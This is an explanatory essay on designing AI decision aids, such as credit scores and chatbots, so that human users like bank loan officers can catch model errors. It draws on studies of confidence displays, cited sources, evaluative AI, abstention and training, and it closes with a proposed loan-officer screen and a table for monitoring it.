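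Heatmaps raised the radiologists' accuracy by 9.7 points when the model was right (r) and lowered it by 6.9 points when the model was wrong (w). Overall, accuracy rose by about 8 points. If the model had been right on only half the X-rays and the radiologists had responded the same way, the gain would have been 1.4 points. A bank that reads such a trial should therefore look for both r and w and recalculate the overall gain using its own model's error rate.

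Even then the answer is approximate, because people change how they use advice as they learn how good it is. Ahn and colleagues told some participants after each prediction whether the couple had wanted a second date. These participants moved closer to the model's estimates on average, but they also went against its advice 6.6% of the time, compared with 3.2% for the others. They were especially likely to do so after following advice that had turned out worse than their own first guess. A loan officer may wait two years to learn whether a borrower defaults, so she will adjust much more slowly than participants who learn the outcome within seconds.

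## Designing outputs and procedures that help people catch errors

Explanations seem to improve decisions mainly when they let someone check the model's answer. A bank can also make checking easier by changing how it words a score, what it shows beside the score, when the officer sees the score, how she learns to use it, and which files get one. Most of these changes take time, and experiments support some of them much better than others.

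### Wording the score

The officer's screen could replace 0.32 with "Of 100 applicants with this score, about 32 default within two years. The bank normally refuses above 25." This gives her the scale, the period and the threshold, and it states the risk as a natural frequency (a count of people) instead of a probability. The change takes almost no effort. But a score next to its threshold is in effect a recommendation, so the bank should expect officers to treat it as one.

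Many systems also display a confidence figure, the model's estimate of how likely its prediction is to be right. This can be baffling in credit scoring, where a default risk of 32% means the model predicts repayment with 68% confidence, yet the bank refuses the loan. The loan officer would learn more from how similar applicants fared, such as the 28 defaults among 140 salaried applicants in the earlier calibration check.

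When a model makes a yes-or-no prediction, showing its confidence affects what people do. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, had 72 people recruited online predict whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. Participants made their own prediction and then chose between it and the model's. Some also saw how many times out of 10 the model was right about similar people. They switched to the model's prediction more often when this number was above 8, and perhaps a little less often when it was below 6. Participants who didn't see the number switched about equally often at every level of confidence.

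But the display did not make the final predictions more accurate. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the model 75%, and the model did better at every level of its confidence. The cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, so they gained nothing by going back to their own judgment. On the easy cases they mostly agreed with the model already. A loan officer can use a confidence figure to choose which files to check more closely, but the bank benefits only if she knows or can find out something the model lacks.

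Even then, the extra fact has to affect accuracy. Zhang and colleagues told half the participants that the model had no information about marital status, the most useful of the eight facts in each profile. This did not change how often they switched to the model's prediction, which was reasonable, because the model was almost as accurate without it.

If a model's confidence is exaggerated, a loan officer can't use the figure to find weak predictions, and she has good reason to ignore it once she finds out. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a study that may tempt designers to exaggerate anyway, because people made more accurate decisions when a model appeared more confident than it was. As with the 100 loan files, the improvement may only have come from people following a better model more often.

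### Sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested what helps people catch a language model's mistakes. Its 308 participants each received eight difficult factual questions, with answers from an invented model called Theta that was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither.

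| What came with Theta's answer | People's accuracy when Theta was right | People's accuracy when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people follow Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone made them follow right answers more and wrong answers less. Theta was right half the time, and people's overall accuracy was highest, at about 53%, when they saw sources alone. If people responded the same way to a system that was right more than about 57% of the time, they would do better with both explanations and sources.

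Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source were right only 37% of the time, even though the sources were real and mostly accurate. Those who had sources but didn't open them were right 24% of the time. The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with. Opening sources roughly doubled the time spent on a question, from 1.1 to 2.1 minutes.

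Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Because only three explanations were contradictory, other differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. People still accepted most of the answers with contradictory explanations, so designers can't count on users to notice the problem. Kim and colleagues suggest having software find and highlight contradictions.

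A bank that uses a language model to read payslips could apply both findings. The screen should show the payslip next to the income the model extracted from it, so the officer can compare them without clicking. A program should highlight figures that differ, such as a monthly income of 2,900 euros on the application and 2,300 on the payslip.

### Whether customers check a bank's chatbot

Customers who ask a bank's chatbot about a repayment fee want to finish a task, and may not think to check the answer. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) looked for evidence on whether people in this position recognise that an answer may need checking, whether they check it, and whether they rely on it. Direct studies of organisations' own advisers are rare, so most of the 18 studies they compare come from related settings such as search and quizzes.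 All 18 examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined scepticism. Researchers therefore know little about how often customers check answers from an organisation's AI adviser.

A general warning is the easiest safeguard to add, but it has the weakest evidence behind it. In one study, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Describing where a system tends to fail looks more promising. Cabrera and colleagues found that such descriptions helped people detect errors in three kinds of task.

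A warning may not protect the organisation either. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. A bank would do better to display the relevant clause of the loan contract below each answer, and to refer customers to staff for the kinds of question its chatbot often gets wrong.

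### Separate advice from each kind of data

Some models combine several kinds of data into one verdict. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested whether people catch more errors when they can also see what the model concluded from each kind, since a conflict could warn them of a mistake. In the study, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced. Everyone saw the AI system's overall verdict, and half also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical specifications.

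| | Followed right advice: overall verdict only | Followed right advice: separate verdicts too | Overruled wrong advice: overall verdict only | Overruled wrong advice: separate verdicts too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cars | 69.8% | 74.7% | 41.9% | 35.8% |
| Photographs and specifications agreed | 70.8% | 80.0% | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Photographs and specifications disagreed | 68.8% | 69.4% | 46.2% | 46.7% |

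The separate verdicts changed people's behaviour only when they agreed, and people then followed the system more often whether it was right or wrong. People took agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the system was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Overall accuracy rose by about two points, which was not statistically significant. Even the best of the four groups was right only 67% of the time, so people would have done better by copying the system.

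Both verdicts also came from the same language model, so any error in what it had learned about car prices could affect both. Similarly, a bank might display one score based on an applicant's payment record and another based on her account transactions. If both scores relied on the same wrongly recorded late payments, their agreement would be little evidence that either was right.

The researchers propose showing separate verdicts only when they conflict, telling people what a conflict implies about the system's reliability, and explaining the conflict instead of defending each verdict. They haven't tested these ideas. Telling people what a conflict implies works only if conflicts predict errors, which a bank can check in its own records before it changes the display.

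### Evidence for and against instead of a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that software should often give no recommendation. He imagines two friends with equally good judgment. Bluster always announces the right decision and defends it, while Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and tells you what speaks for and against it. His argument has three steps:

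1. People who receive a recommendation tend to fixate on it, and an explanation that defends it makes this worse.
2. Experts usually narrow a decision down to a few likely options by intuition, then look for evidence for and against each.
3. Software should therefore supply evidence about whichever options the person is considering, and leave the choice to her.

Miller calls this evaluative AI. He recommends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where someone is accountable and has time to explore. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that the approach takes more effort from users, who may prefer a simple recommendation.

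Tests have given mixed results. Le and colleagues (2024) found that people classified house prices more accurately when shown evidence for and against each class than when given a recommendation, and took no longer. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. In that study, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. Kornowicz measured their errors with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

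| Help from the model | Brier score | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommended probability | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Both | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in Brier score were not statistically significant, but all three groups that received evidence were significantly slower than the other two. Only 63% of the people who saw evidence only on request asked for it in every case. The evidence consisted of Shapley values sorted into those that raised the estimate and those that lowered it, so it added no facts to those participants could already see. A fairer test of Miller's idea would give people new facts to weigh.

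Whether support includes a recommendation may affect which mistakes people make. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Accuracy was about the same with and without help. But people who received recommendations needed less evidence to report a theme, while those who explored the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much as people working alone. Exploring the evidence took 48.5 seconds per case, compared with 28.9 for a recommendation alone.

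Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a hidden bias because it would lead to more false accusations in a criminal investigation. However, participants who worked alone were very reluctant to report a theme, so the recommendations may have prevented some misses as well as causing false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the earlier figures, a default costs the bank three times what a good loan earns, so a screen that makes officers more willing to lend could lose the bank money even if the number of mistakes stays the same.

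Emergencies leave little time to explore options. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 35 trauma doctors and other providers decide under time limits whether 12 simulated patients needed a transfusion or brain surgery. Participants made more correct decisions with a display that summarised the patient's condition and then gave a recommendation than with no AI support, even though some of the recommendations were wrong. The summary alone was not significantly better than no AI support. However, the two displays did not differ significantly from each other either, so the recommendation may not have caused the improvement.

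Consumer loans are frequent and mostly routine, so Miller's own criteria suggest keeping the score for them. Presenting evidence for and against makes more sense for a large business loan that an officer considers over several days.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A less radical change is to keep the recommendation but make people think before they use it. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested having people decide before seeing the advice, making them wait for it, and giving it only on request. According to Miller, people followed wrong advice slightly less often than with ordinary explanations, but their overall performance did not significantly improve, and they liked these designs least.

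Having people decide before they see the model's advice may not improve accuracy, because they then reject more good advice as well as more bad advice, as Mastrianni and colleagues report from earlier research. If the model is right 80% of the time, a 2.5-point drop in how often people follow correct advice cancels out the gain from a 10-point drop in how often they follow wrong advice.

Two experiments fit the earlier suggestion that hurried people keep the first answer they have. Rastogi and colleagues showed people a prediction at the start, and people moved further away from wrong predictions when they had more time. Cao and colleagues had people decide first, and people were more willing to accept the advice afterwards when they had more time. Swaroop and colleagues found that, under time pressure, giving advice first led to faster decisions with similar accuracy. An officer with two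 minutes per file may thus gain little from deciding first.

A bank should ask for a first decision either on every file or on files chosen at random. If it tried to save time by asking only on files with scores near the threshold, officers would soon learn that a request meant a borderline score.

Extra steps can also cause resentment. Mastrianni and colleagues cite a study of ophthalmologists who disliked measures against bias, such as having to justify certain decisions, because of the extra work. But the forecasters in Goodwin's experiment did better when they had to record a reason, so when a bank's officers complain about a step, the bank should drop it only if it doesn't catch errors.

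### Training on the model's successes and failures

Officers usually learn how a model behaves from whichever files arrive, so they may not see its rarer mistakes for years. Mozannar and colleagues (2022) instead chose examples to teach people when to leave a question to a model. In their experiments, which Barot describes, people either answered questions about passages of text or handed them to the model. The training examples included cases where the model was confident and right, confident and wrong, and unsure. People who trained on them were better at deciding when to hand a question over.

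The confident mistakes are especially useful, because a confidence display would not warn anyone about them. The bank's training examples for officers could include a salaried applicant whose score of 30% was too high, a self-employed one whose score of 30% was too low, and a file with another customer's late payments. They should also include plenty of ordinary files that the model got right, because officers who see mostly failures may conclude that the score is worthless.

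The bank can only teach people to catch mistakes it has already found, and those lessons can go out of date. Zhang and colleagues point out that an update that makes the model more accurate overall may still lead people to accept or reject its advice at the wrong times. Each update should therefore come with a short list of changes and a few new practice files.

### Withholding the score

A model can also abstain, giving no output on some cases and passing them to a person. Vendors like to report how accurate a model is on the cases it keeps. Suppose a model would be right on 80 of 100 loan files. It abstains on the 30 where its confidence is lowest, and it would have been right on 18 of those. It is then right on 62 of the other 70, or 89%, which looks like a large improvement.

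Whether the bank gains depends on the 30 files that the officer now decides alone. If she gets 16 right, the total falls from 80 to 78. If she gets 22 right because she has facts that the model lacks, the total rises to 84. In the income experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people were less accurate than the model even when its confidence was low, so handing them those cases would have made the results worse.

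Little direct evidence exists on how people handle cases that a model leaves to them. The closest result that Kornowicz cites comes from Ma and colleagues (2023), who showed recommendations only when the model was more likely to be right than the participant. Participants thought more independently and followed wrong advice less often. They still saw explanations when the recommendation was hidden, so they had some help even in those cases.

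The reason for low confidence also matters. A calibrated default risk of 50% is as uncertain as a yes-or-no prediction can be, but the model may have estimated it from thousands of similar borrowers. Nobody can say which of them will default, and a loan officer has no particular advantage over the model. She is more likely to have an advantage when the file contains contradictory figures, an important document is missing, or the applicant belongs to a group on which the bank never tested the model. A bank should therefore withhold scores for reasons like these rather than for uncertainty alone.

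### A new screen for the loan officer

The loan officer's screen could combine several of these ideas. When she opened a file, she would first see the applicant's documents next to the figures taken from them, with any contradictions highlighted. In the earlier case of the two late payments, the screen would highlight the different dates of birth on the payment record and the application. She would then remove the payments before any score could influence her.

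She then records whether she would lend and any important fact that the model cannot use. The screen shows the score only after she has done this, as a number of defaults per 100 applicants, with the bank's threshold and the record for similar applicants. If a problem in the file makes the score unreliable, the screen shows the problem instead of a score.

When her decision conflicts with the score, she can change a figure and rerun the model. For the applicant with the new job, she enters the future salary. If the score fell from 32% to 22%, she would know that low income was a large part of the problem. The new score is only a guide, because the model was trained on data from people who already earned such salaries, not people about to start earning them.

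She must give a reason for her final decision whenever she disagrees with the score, even if she ends up following it. If the bank required reasons only for overruling the score, following it would always be less work.

Suppose all this adds two minutes to each file. An officer with 30 files a day would spend an extra hour, which might cost the bank 40 euros. If each default costs the bank 4,500 euros, the extra work would pay for itself by preventing one default every 112 working days. It would take longer to pay off if it also led her to refuse good customers.

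No experiment has tested this combination, so the bank should introduce it for a randomly chosen half of its officers and compare the two groups' decisions. It should also mix some closed files with known outcomes into its test sessions, some of them with deliberate errors.

| Element | What it should achieve | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Documents beside the figures, with contradictions highlighted | Officers correct errors in the file before they see a score | They miss deliberate errors in test files, or dismiss highlights within a second or two |
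| First decision before the score | Officers form their own view | They enter the same decision on almost every file, or reject right advice as often as wrong advice |
| Score as a frequency, with the threshold and the record for similar applicants | Officers know what the score means and where it is weak | They answer questions about its meaning wrongly, or treat salaried and self-employed applicants near 30 alike |
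| Rerunning the model with a changed figure | Officers learn how much a new fact should count | They try one figure after another until the score supports their first decision |
| A reason after every disagreement | Officers think again, whichever way they decide | The same stock phrase appears in most files |
| Training on chosen files | Officers recognise the model's typical mistakes | They do well on the training files but not on new ones, or get worse after a model update |
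| No score for files with specified problems | Officers decide where they know more than the model | The scores that the bank withheld but kept on record turn out to be more accurate than the officers' decisions |
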